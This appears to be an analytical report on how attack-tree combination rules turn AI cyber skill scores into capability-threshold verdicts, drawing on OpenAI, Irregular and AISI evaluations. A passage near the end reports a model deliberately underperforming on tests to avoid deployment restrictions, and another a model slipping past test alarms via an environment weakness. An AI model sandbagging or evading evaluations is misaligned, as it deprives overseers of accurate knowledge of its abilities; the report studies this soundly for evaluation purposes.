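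Kaufman defends the method more generally because it makes people think through each step. He notes that businesses often estimate what share of people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each stage. He thinks these estimates work fairly well, and much better than a single guess, though he gives no data. His example supports using measured rates more than guessed ones, because a business can measure what share of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, which is the conditional rate that the chain rule needs.

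This objection partly applies to AI evaluators. If a model succeeds in 99 of 100 runs, they can record 0.99 without worrying about sounding overconfident. But separate skill tests still measure average success rates, not conditional ones. Where experts estimate the leaf values by judgement, the objection applies in full.

The bias can also push estimates up. An expert who avoids extreme numbers may give 0.1 to a step that the model completes once in a hundred attempts. With three such steps, the product would be a thousand times too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a mirror-image error at OR nodes. Suppose an attacker can try five independent ways in, each with a true success rate of 0.05. The chance that at least one works is 0.23. If an expert cautiously gives each 0.2, the estimate becomes 0.67.

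### Skills needed in more than one place

Shared leaves can also make the product wrong. Suppose the root requires two branches, and each branch needs the same skill, with a value of 0.6, and a separate step of its own, with a value of 0.9. Working node by node, the analyst gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for each branch and 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29 for the root. If one success at the shared skill serves both branches, the correct value is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49.

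The analyst first has to decide whether the model needs to succeed at reconnaissance only once. If reconnaissance produces a map that both branches use, one success is enough. If the model has to repeat reconnaissance in another part of the network, the tree needs two leaves with the same value. The root is then 0.29 if the two attempts are independent, 0.39 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.49 if they always succeed or fail together.

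Counting a leaf twice can also make a result too high. If an analyst redrew the four-leaf example as two complete routes under a single OR node, the leaves for movement and staying undetected would appear in both routes. For an attacker who can try both ways in, the node-by-node calculation would then give model A 0.087, the earlier figure for two separate attacks, instead of 0.0736.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved in 2022 that some pairs of operators avoid these errors. Both operators have to be idempotent, which means that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. The maximum and the minimum of 0.6 and 0.6 are both 0.6, while the product is 0.36. The pair also has to be absorbing:

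x ▽ (x △ y) = x

In words, if x is enough by itself, offering the attacker "x and also y" as another alternative does not change the result.

Their counterexample shows why idempotence alone is not enough. A tree offers a choice between step a, with a difficulty of 1, and steps a and b together, where b has a difficulty of 2. Step a is sufficient by itself, so it is the only route without an unnecessary step. An analyst looking for the hardest step on any route would take the maximum at both AND and OR nodes. This node-by-node calculation returns 2, but the correct answer is 1.

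| Quantity | OR, AND | Idempotent | Absorbing | Safe with shared leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest step on the best route | Maximum, minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required attacker skill | Minimum, maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success probability of the likeliest route | Maximum, product | No | Yes | No |
| Cheapest cost | Minimum, sum | No | Yes | No |
| Hardest step on any route | Maximum, maximum | Yes | No | No |

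An analyst who uses the maximum and the minimum therefore gets 0.6 for the two-branch tree whether the shared skill appears once or twice. Splitting a step into equal parts did not change the result under these rules either. This stability is convenient, but 0.6 can still be the wrong probability. If the three steps are independent, the model completes the attack 49% of the time.

### Calculating with shared leaves

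Where the operators are not safe, the analyst needs a different method. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree:

- root = AND(OR(a, b), OR(b, c))

Completing b is enough to reach the root, and so is completing both a and c. In the example, a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4, so the cheapest attack is b, at a cost of 2. The node-by-node algorithm selects b in both branches, counts its cost twice and returns 4.

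With probabilities, the algorithm can also pick the wrong route. Suppose a and c each have a value of 0.7 and b has 0.6. Using the maximum for OR and the product for AND, the algorithm chooses a in one branch and c in the other and returns 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even though b alone would give 0.6.

Their solution is to convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart in which each question asks whether the attacker completes a particular leaf. The questions come in a fixed order, and no path through the chart includes the same question twice. For this tree, the chart could be:

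1. Does the attacker complete b? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the attacker complete a? If yes, go to question 3. If no, the attack fails.
3. Does the attacker complete c? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, it fails.

The analyst gives success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, then works backwards from the last question. The value of each question is the larger of two numbers, the value after "no" and the leaf value multiplied by the value after "yes":

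- Question 3: max(0, 0.7 × 1) = 0.7
- Question 2: max(0, 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.49
- Question 1: max(0.49, 0.6 × 1) = 0.6

The result is correct because each path counts b at most once. To find the chance that at least one route succeeds when the attacker tries every step, the analyst replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the chances of "yes" and "no". If the steps are independent, the value at question 1 is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.796. Fault tree analysts already used a similar method to calculate failure probabilities.

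The calculation is quick once the diagram exists, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. That number also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is a hard problem. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues reduce the work by analysing separately any part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its own top node.

No method is likely to be fast on every tree. Budde and Stoelinga had already proved that finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves can be shared, so a fast general method would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known. Their proof uses satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to "true" or "false" to meet a list of conditions, such as "x is true or y is false".

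One way to turn such a problem into an attack tree is to give each variable two leaves, one for "true" and one for "false", under an OR node. Each condition becomes another OR node, over the leaves that would meet it. The root is an AND node over all these OR nodes. With 50 variables, every successful attack needs at least 50 leaves, one for each variable. An attack with exactly 50 leaves picks one value for each variable and meets all the conditions, so it solves the original problem. Finding such an attack is difficult because the same leaf can appear under its variable and under many conditions.

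The trees in AI evaluation are usually small enough for this not to matter. A tree with 20 leaves has about a million combinations of successes and failures, and an ordinary computer can check them all.

### Ways in and required steps that are missing

Omissions are harder to correct, because no calculation can reveal a step missing from the tree. But if the other leaf values are right, a missing alternative can only make the estimate too low, and a missing required step can only make it too high. The rule for missing alternatives holds if the attacker picks the best option or tries them all. It can fail if the node's value is a weighted average of its options, because adding a weak option lowers the average.

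The size of the error depends on where the gap is. With the maximum and the product, the largest possible effects on model A are:

- A missing way in could raise its root value from 0.072 to at most 0.08, because entry is already at 0.9.
- A missing substitute for staying undetected could raise it to 0.72.
- A missing route that avoids all four leaves could raise it to any value up to 1.

Adding a missing required step multiplies the product by that step's success rate. If the attack also needs planning, and the model plans well enough half the time, leaving planning out doubles the estimate. With the minimum, leaving planning out changes the estimate only if planning has the lowest score. A tree that omits both required steps and alternative routes could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

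In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) formally define both kinds of gap. In their example, an attacker must reach a safe in the inner room of a building without being seen by a camera. The tree offers two ways in, through a window or through two locked doors. If the inner room also has a roof window, and the tree covers only attacks made while that window is closed, every attack in the tree still works, but the tree leaves out a way in. They call this Under-Match. In Over-Match, the tree covers every way to reach the goal, but completing the listed steps may not be enough.

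Audinot and colleagues recommend Under-Match for finding a weakness in a system and Over-Match for designing defences. The same distinction applies to claims about an AI model. An evaluator needs only one route that would work to show that a model can complete an attack, but needs a tree with no missing alternatives to show that it cannot. They warn that the trees experts draw rarely match a system exactly, because experts do not know everything about the system and often reuse trees from similar ones.

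OpenAI built a test network for a scenario called Leaked Token, in which a model must gain higher privileges, find and use login credentials, move to another machine and collect data. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 Thinking both failed it. GPT-5.2-Codex solved it in at least one of 16 attempts, by what OpenAI calls "an unintended attack path". An attack tree of the intended path would have left out that route.

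This route accounts for the whole difference between GPT-5.2-Codex, which passed 8 of the 11 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which passed 7. OpenAI does not describe the route, and it may be a quirk of the test network. OpenAI also notes that its scenarios contain fewer distractions than a real network, which makes a good route easier to find.

Leaf values can have a related problem. OpenAI says its capture-the-flag tasks test only attack paths that the designers scripted in advance. Even a high score on every task does not show how well a model finds paths the designers had not thought of.

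Asking people whether a tree is complete is an unreliable check. *Fault Trees* reports that people in the experiments with the car that fails to start were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. People also tend to give too little weight to catch-all categories, such as a leaf for "all other ways in". *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error, but still did not fully allow for the missing branches.

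### Redrawing the tree as a check

No single drawing is certain to be right, so an evaluator can draw several and see how much the result changes. Using only the existing scores, the evaluator can also list every route to look for a leaf that the calculation counts twice, and merge leaves that take their values from the same test into a single step. A second team can draw its own tree without seeing the first, which is more likely to reveal a missing route than asking the first team to review its own work.

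Other checks need new tests. The table compares the original four-leaf example with three redrawn versions. It uses invented scores for the new leaves and takes the maximum at OR nodes.

| Drawing | A, product | B, product | A, minimum | B, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Entry and movement merged and tested together (A succeeds at 0.75, B at 0.40) | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
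| Another required step added (0.6 for both) | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Finishing before a response added as an alternative to staying undetected (0.4 for both) | 0.288 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Using the product, the evaluator would report a range of 0.043 to 0.288 for model A and 0.075 to 0.200 for model B. These ranges exclude the earlier version that split movement into four equal scores, because it contradicts the measured success rate for movement. The evaluator should also state which drawing produced each end of each range.

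Model B is ahead in every version of the tree except the last. Model A reaches the top of its range only if speed can replace staying undetected. A test with defenders who respond to an attack would therefore do more to settle the ranking than further runs of the existing tests.

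## How does the combination rule decide whether a capability threshold is met?

A developer has to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold in the four-leaf example is a root value of 0.15. The table shows whether the model reaches it under five combination rules, all applied to the same leaf values.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Who reaches 0.15 |
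|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the four leaves | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |
| Best way in, then the geometric mean of the required steps | 0.42 | 0.50 | Both |
| Best way in, then the product | 0.072 | 0.125 | Neither |
| Both ways in tried, then the product | 0.0736 | 0.1875 | Only B |
| Best way in, then the minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | Only B |

The last three rules each give the probability of a completed attack under particular conditions, so an evaluator can use evidence to help choose between them, such as whether model B gets a second try at entry. The first two rules do not give a probability. If the developer chose 0.15 because it would tolerate at most 15 successes in 100 attempts, comparing an average with that number is a mistake.

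### Why a cut-off belongs to one rule

Some cut-offs can be converted between the product and the geometric mean, but the conversion depends on the number of steps. For three steps, a product of 0.15 corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.53, which neither model reaches. For ten steps, the same product corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.83. A developer who kept a geometric-mean cut-off of 0.53 after redrawing the same attack with ten steps would therefore make the threshold much easier to reach, because a product of only about 0.002 would be enough.

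There is no general way to convert a threshold on the product into an equivalent threshold on the minimum, because the two rules can rank models differently. Suppose a third model has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for the three required steps. Its product is 0.162, which meets the threshold, while model B's product of 0.125 does not. But the third model's minimum is 0.2 and model B's is 0.5, so any cut-off on the minimum that includes the third model also includes model B.

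A developer who does not know which rule is right can still check whether the verdict depends on it. The ranges given earlier for positively dependent steps and a single way in were 0.072 to 0.10 for model A and 0.125 to 0.50 for model B. Model A is below the 0.15 threshold throughout its range. Model B's range includes the threshold, so the developer can't tell whether model B has reached it. OpenAI faced a similar question about real models in 2026.

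### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

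A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The definition names two ways to do this:

- automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets
- automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws

Either item in OpenAI's definition is enough, so the definition has the form of an OR node. The list is open-ended, because OpenAI introduces it with "including".

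OpenAI then examined past incidents that had caused severe harm in either way. According to OpenAI, every one of them required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. As a tree, this gives:

- High = OR(automated operations, automated exploitation)
- each alternative = AND(discovery, end-to-end automation, consistency)

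When both alternatives require the same three skills, the OR node no longer affects the result, because a model with all three satisfies both alternatives and a model that lacks any of them satisfies neither.

This makes the working rule stricter than the definition. A model that could find and exploit flaws automatically, but could not run a whole attack, would seem to meet the definition's second alternative but fail the three-skill rule. Past incidents also support the rule less than they appear to, because they show which skills an attack needs but not which of them the model must supply. An attacker who already had two of the skills might need AI only for the third.

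An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raises the related objection that the High threshold is vague and that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything.

### "Necessary but not sufficient"

OpenAI tests each skill with a different evaluation: professional capture-the-flag tasks for discovering exploits, CVE-Bench for consistency, and its own cyber range for end-to-end automation. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a level of performance it treats as a sign that a model may have the capability.

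A model has to reach all three cut-offs. This is equivalent to dividing each score by its cut-off and checking that the smallest result is at least 1, so the rule is similar to taking the minimum. An excellent score on one test can't make up for a shortfall on another. Unlike the minimum in the four-leaf example, the rule does not estimate how often an attack would succeed. OpenAI doesn't give numbers for the three cyber cut-offs in its written account, although it does give a reference point for a biology test, an expert score of 36.4%.

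OpenAI calls excelling on all three evaluations "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the High threshold because the tests have gaps. For example, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the cyber range has no defenders who might interrupt the attack. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results along with other evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

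The rule determined the verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025. The model had the best capture-the-flag results of any OpenAI model to date and solved 87% of CVE-Bench, but OpenAI kept it below High because it lacked consistency. OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with large-scale attacks. Averaging the three tests could have let the model's strength at finding exploits offset its inconsistency.

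The range's combined pass rate, by contrast, is an average over scenarios, so a model can fail the scenario about evading detection and make up for it by passing an easier one. The rate also depends on which scenarios OpenAI includes. In December, the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of 11 scenarios, or 82%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI added four scenarios in February, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed them all. Its rate fell to 9 of 15, or 60%, although its results on the original 11 were the same. It would have met a fixed 70% cut-off in December but not in February.

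### How GPT-5.3-Codex came to count as High

OpenAI had expected a model to reach High soon. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach that level. Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three evaluations. The table compares it with its predecessor, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

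| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag tasks | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |
| Verdict | Below High | Treated as High |

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and checking the identity of people who often used its riskier functions. Passing the three tests was a necessary condition for High capability and did not prove it, but it was enough to trigger the safeguards.

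Part of the change could be due to chance. If the CVE-Bench cut-off was the same for both models, it lay above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI did 102 runs (34 tasks, three times each), so the two models differ by about three successes. The standard error of each score is also about three percentage points, even if all the runs are independent. Repeating the test could have put the older model above the cut-off or the newer one below it. The improvement on the range was much larger.

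GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios on the range (80%), but one of the three it failed tests whether a model can evade detection tools. An evaluator who treats staying undetected as a required step would not let the 12 passes offset that failure. The model also failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. These results explain why OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, but OpenAI still applied the safeguards.

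### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The Critical threshold is also an OR. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools but no human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from end to end.

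OpenAI applied this definition to GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including during training.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it developed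 working exploits for both.

All of this evidence concerns the first condition. OpenAI did not need to show that Astra met the second, because meeting one is enough. But the first condition has several required parts, including "many" systems and "without human intervention". A browser and an operating system are only two systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results generalise.

Later results from a related model add evidence of breadth. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released on 5 November, found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and helped develop exploits for 588 unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's researchers used the model to get at least the Firefox results, so we can't tell from these numbers how much it could do without people.

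A model could meet the first condition for Critical by finding and exploiting flaws, yet fail the three-skill rule for High because it could not run a whole attack, even though Critical is supposed to be the higher level. OpenAI could avoid this by treating any model that meets either Critical condition as High too, whatever its scores on the three tests.

OpenAI released Astra although it reached Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, announced the launch with stronger protections. The definitions may change, because the company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

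### Other developers' rules

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has collected its member companies' cyber thresholds. The table shows how four of them combine their conditions. Companies revise their thresholds, so the current wording may differ.

| Company | Condition | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enables a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | AND |
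| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown flaws, developing complex malware or running extensive intrusions | OR, with an open-ended list |
| Meta | Automates the takeover of a well-protected corporate network; or finds and exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them; or causes widespread economic damage through fraud | Three separate outcomes |
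| Microsoft, Critical level | Helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major flaws, or enables experts to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | OR |

Suppose a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software faster than defenders can fix them, but cannot run a whole attack. It would meet one of Meta's outcomes, and it could also meet Amazon's condition if a moderately skilled person could use it this way. It would not be High under OpenAI's three-skill rule. The companies could therefore disagree about the model even if they accepted the same test results.

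The thresholds also differ in what they measure. Another member's threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", refers to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which the attack tree's root value cannot establish by itself.

These definitions combine capabilities or outcomes. They do not state how to combine scores from different tests, and the Frontier Model Forum reports no agreed method. It recommends a holistic assessment based on several evaluations, since one result is unlikely to settle the matter, and says it "remains unclear" which combination of evidence is needed. It suggests checking whether a model performs significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

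- helping to plan an attack
- discovering an unknown flaw
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges inside a system
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a hardened target

The Forum wants developers to consider these five capabilities together, as a "constellation". On an attack tree, however, the autonomous attack is a root, and the other four are steps towards such an attack. A model that succeeds at the autonomous attack has already shown the capability the threshold is about, even if it scores poorly on a separate malware test. High scores on the other four don't show this, because the model may still fail to combine them.

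Unlike a fixed formula, holistic judgement lets reviewers give less weight to a flawed test. But two teams can reach opposite verdicts from the same results, and an outsider can't tell whether a team changed its standard after seeing the scores. A developer could limit these problems by stating before testing which single failures would rule out meeting the threshold and which successes would be enough to meet it.

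### Inability arguments

Some failures seem to settle the verdict without any formula. An inability argument has this form:

1. Every route to the attack includes a certain step.
2. The model cannot complete that step.
3. The model therefore cannot complete the attack.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about its early models. In 2025, it said its models' limitations had until then made it confident that they were safe to release, even without safeguards.

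In the four-leaf tree, a model's failure to stay undetected supports the argument that the threshold is not met, because both routes require staying undetected. Failure at persuasion does not support it, because an attacker can use the software flaw instead.

The argument also works with probabilities, and the upper Fréchet bound makes it unnecessary to choose between the product and the minimum. If model A stays undetected in only 10% of attempts, it can complete the attack in at most 10%, which is below the cut-off of 0.15. Model B's weakest required step has a value of 0.5, so the argument does not show that model B is below the cut-off.

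The evaluator needs many runs to establish this. If model A stays undetected in 2 of 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.28, well above the cut-off. If it stays undetected in 20 of 200 runs, the observed rate is the same but the limit falls to about 0.14.

The argument fails if there is another way to reach the goal. GPT-5.3-Codex nearly provided an example in the range scenario about evading detection. It set off too many alarms to complete the task as intended, but found a weakness in the test environment that let it get around them. OpenAI fixed the weakness, and the model failed the scenario after that. Whether that failure shows that the model cannot evade detection depends on how often real networks contain similar weaknesses.

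Outside help can also supply the missing step. With the earlier helper, who keeps the attack undetected with probability 0.7, the root values rise to 0.504 for model A and 0.175 for model B. Both values exceed 0.15, although neither model's did without help under the same rule. The Preparedness Framework likewise lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a possible argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm by itself, but does not list it as protection against malicious users, who could do some steps themselves.

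A model may also be able to do more than it shows. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Rules based on required steps are especially vulnerable to this because hiding a single required skill can reduce the product or the minimum to zero, whereas it can lower an average of four leaves by at most 0.25.

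OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome deliberate underperformance by the model, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The company also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that a model trained to refuse is not mistaken for one that lacks the skill.

Apollo also warned that the model's growing abilities may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what it cannot do. Apollo's evidence came from short tests of sabotage in AI research, which do not directly measure cyber skills. But OpenAI's framework makes a similar point about all the tests it covers. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model. So a finding that a model cannot complete a step needs rechecking when new tools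 appear.

### False alarms and missed dangers

No rule avoids both kinds of error. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it has all three of OpenAI's skills. A model passes the test for a skill 90% of the time if it has the skill and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If errors on different tests are independent, the chance that a developer applies safeguards is as follows.

| Tests needed to trigger safeguards | Model with all three skills | Model lacking one skill |
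|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | 16% |
| Any two | 97% | 85% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring a model to pass all three tests matches the structure of the attack, but it misses more than a quarter of the dangerous models because a mistake on any test is enough to clear them. A rule that accepts any one pass misses almost none of them, but it flags nearly every model that lacks a skill.

The best rule depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If the two kinds of model in the table are equally common, requiring all three passes is best when a missed danger is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Accepting any two is best between about 2.8 and 5.4 times, and accepting any one between about 5.4 and 8 times. Above about 8 times, the developer would do best to apply safeguards to every model without waiting for the tests.

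A developer can keep the three-part rule and still miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the cut-off on each test. If a capable model passed each test 97% of the time, it would pass all three 91% of the time. But more models that lack a skill would also pass.

False alarms cause harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defenders' efforts to fix flaws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements for evidence and safety reviews slow its releases.

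A missed danger could do far more harm, given what OpenAI counts as severe. The commentary on the Preparedness Framework gives a reason to worry less about misuse: a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers, and small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This is a reasonable argument about customers, but it does not cover what a model does before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical.

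The consequences of an error also depend on what the developer does when it is unsure. For Astra, OpenAI restricted some work as soon as it could not rule out Critical, then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence before it reached a verdict. If Astra had turned out below the threshold, the false alarm would have caused a few weeks of delay and extra monitoring. Temporary measures like these make a low cut-off easier to accept, if the developer can apply them before a model has access to outside systems.

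## Do composed scores agree with end-to-end tests?

An analyst can check a combination rule by having a model attempt the whole attack and comparing its completion rate with the rule's prediction. Irregular has published both skill scores and whole-attack results for several OpenAI models, and the earliest comparison shows a wide gap.

### GPT-5.2-Codex

Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex a set of atomic tasks, which are well-scoped challenges that each test one skill. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model's average success rate was 79% on network attack simulation, 80% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and 49% on evasion. If an analyst treats the three domains as the required steps of an attack, the rules give:

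- Mean: 69%
- Minimum: 49%
- Product: 31%

Irregular also ran the model on CyScenarioBench, its suite of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. If the model's true completion rate were 31%, the lowest of the three predictions, it would fail all of nine independent attempts less than 4% of the time. All three predictions therefore look too high.

The gap does not by itself refute any of the rules, because the three scores do not measure the steps of those attacks. Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents and includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Some scenarios also include simulated employees the model may have to persuade, a skill that none of the three atomic domains covers. A scenario may also require the same skill several times. If it required each of the three skills three times, and all nine steps were independent, the product would fall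 from 31% to 3%.

The three scores also don't cover planning or recovery from errors. Irregular found that the model had the individual techniques but was unreliable at ordering and adapting them over a long attack. It adds that the model might have done better with a different scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent).

An analyst could add a leaf for planning with a value of 0.1, which would lower the product to 3%. But an analyst who chose that value after seeing the result could explain away any shortfall.

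### Later models

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, published after OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High, found a similar gap. The model often identified a plausible way in but failed to adapt when its earlier assumptions proved wrong. The first complete scenarios in the table below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for Astra and a second, slightly different set of results for Sol. All figures are percentages.

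| Model | Network | Exploitation | Evasion | Mean | Minimum | Product | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79 | 80 | 49 | 69 | 49 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 72 | 53 | 70 | 53 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first set | 98 | 91 | 56 | 82 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second set | 94 | 85 | 51 | 77 | 51 | 41 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 52 | 84 | 52 | 52 | 59 |

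The rows are not perfectly comparable. GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's own coding tool with web search, while GPT-5.2-Codex ran in Irregular's agent. CyScenarioBench had 11 scenarios in the first evaluation of Sol and 10 in the evaluation of Astra. The two sets of results for Sol differ by four to six points in each atomic domain, which moves the product from 50% to 41%.

No rule tracks the improvement from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra well. The success rate on whole scenarios rose from 0% to 59%, while the minimum stayed almost the same and the product rose only from 33% to 52%.

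Astra's result also exceeds its minimum, the 52% for evasion. A whole attack cannot succeed more often than its least reliable required step, so 52% is probably not the success rate of a required step in these scenarios, although chance could explain a difference of seven points. Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once and never failed in the other two domains, so the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. The 52% therefore combines tasks Astra never completed with others it completed more than 52% of the time on average. A scenario that needs only tasks of the second kind would have a higher leaf value for evasion.

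Missing planning could explain Sol's gap but not Astra's. Adding a planning leaf with a probability of about 0.56 would lower Sol's first product from 50% to the observed 28%. Astra's leaf would need a probability of 1.13, which is impossible. For Astra, the scenarios must have been easier than the atomic tasks in some way, or success at one step must have made success at others more likely.

Two of Astra's three scores are already at 100%, so a composed score based on these tasks would miss any further progress in those domains. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Harder leaf tests would help, but their difficulty is hard to judge in advance. Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular had rated Hard and only 30% of those it had rated Medium.

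### AISI's ranges

AISI scores how far a model gets through a single long attack, so its results show roughly where the model stops. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges, one for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The corporate range, called The Last Ones, has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

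The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, average steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

No model completed the corporate range until April 2026, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network there, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

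In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10. In July, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17.

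AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short.

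Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI team responding to alerts. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the external machines, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. A tree for this test should therefore leave out initial entry and give little weight to hiding from human defenders.

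The same model can get very different results on two end-to-end tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench and in every completed run on Zero Energy. A composed score of 52% is close to the first result but far from the second. The analyst therefore has to specify which attack the tree describes before using any such comparison as evidence for or against a rule.

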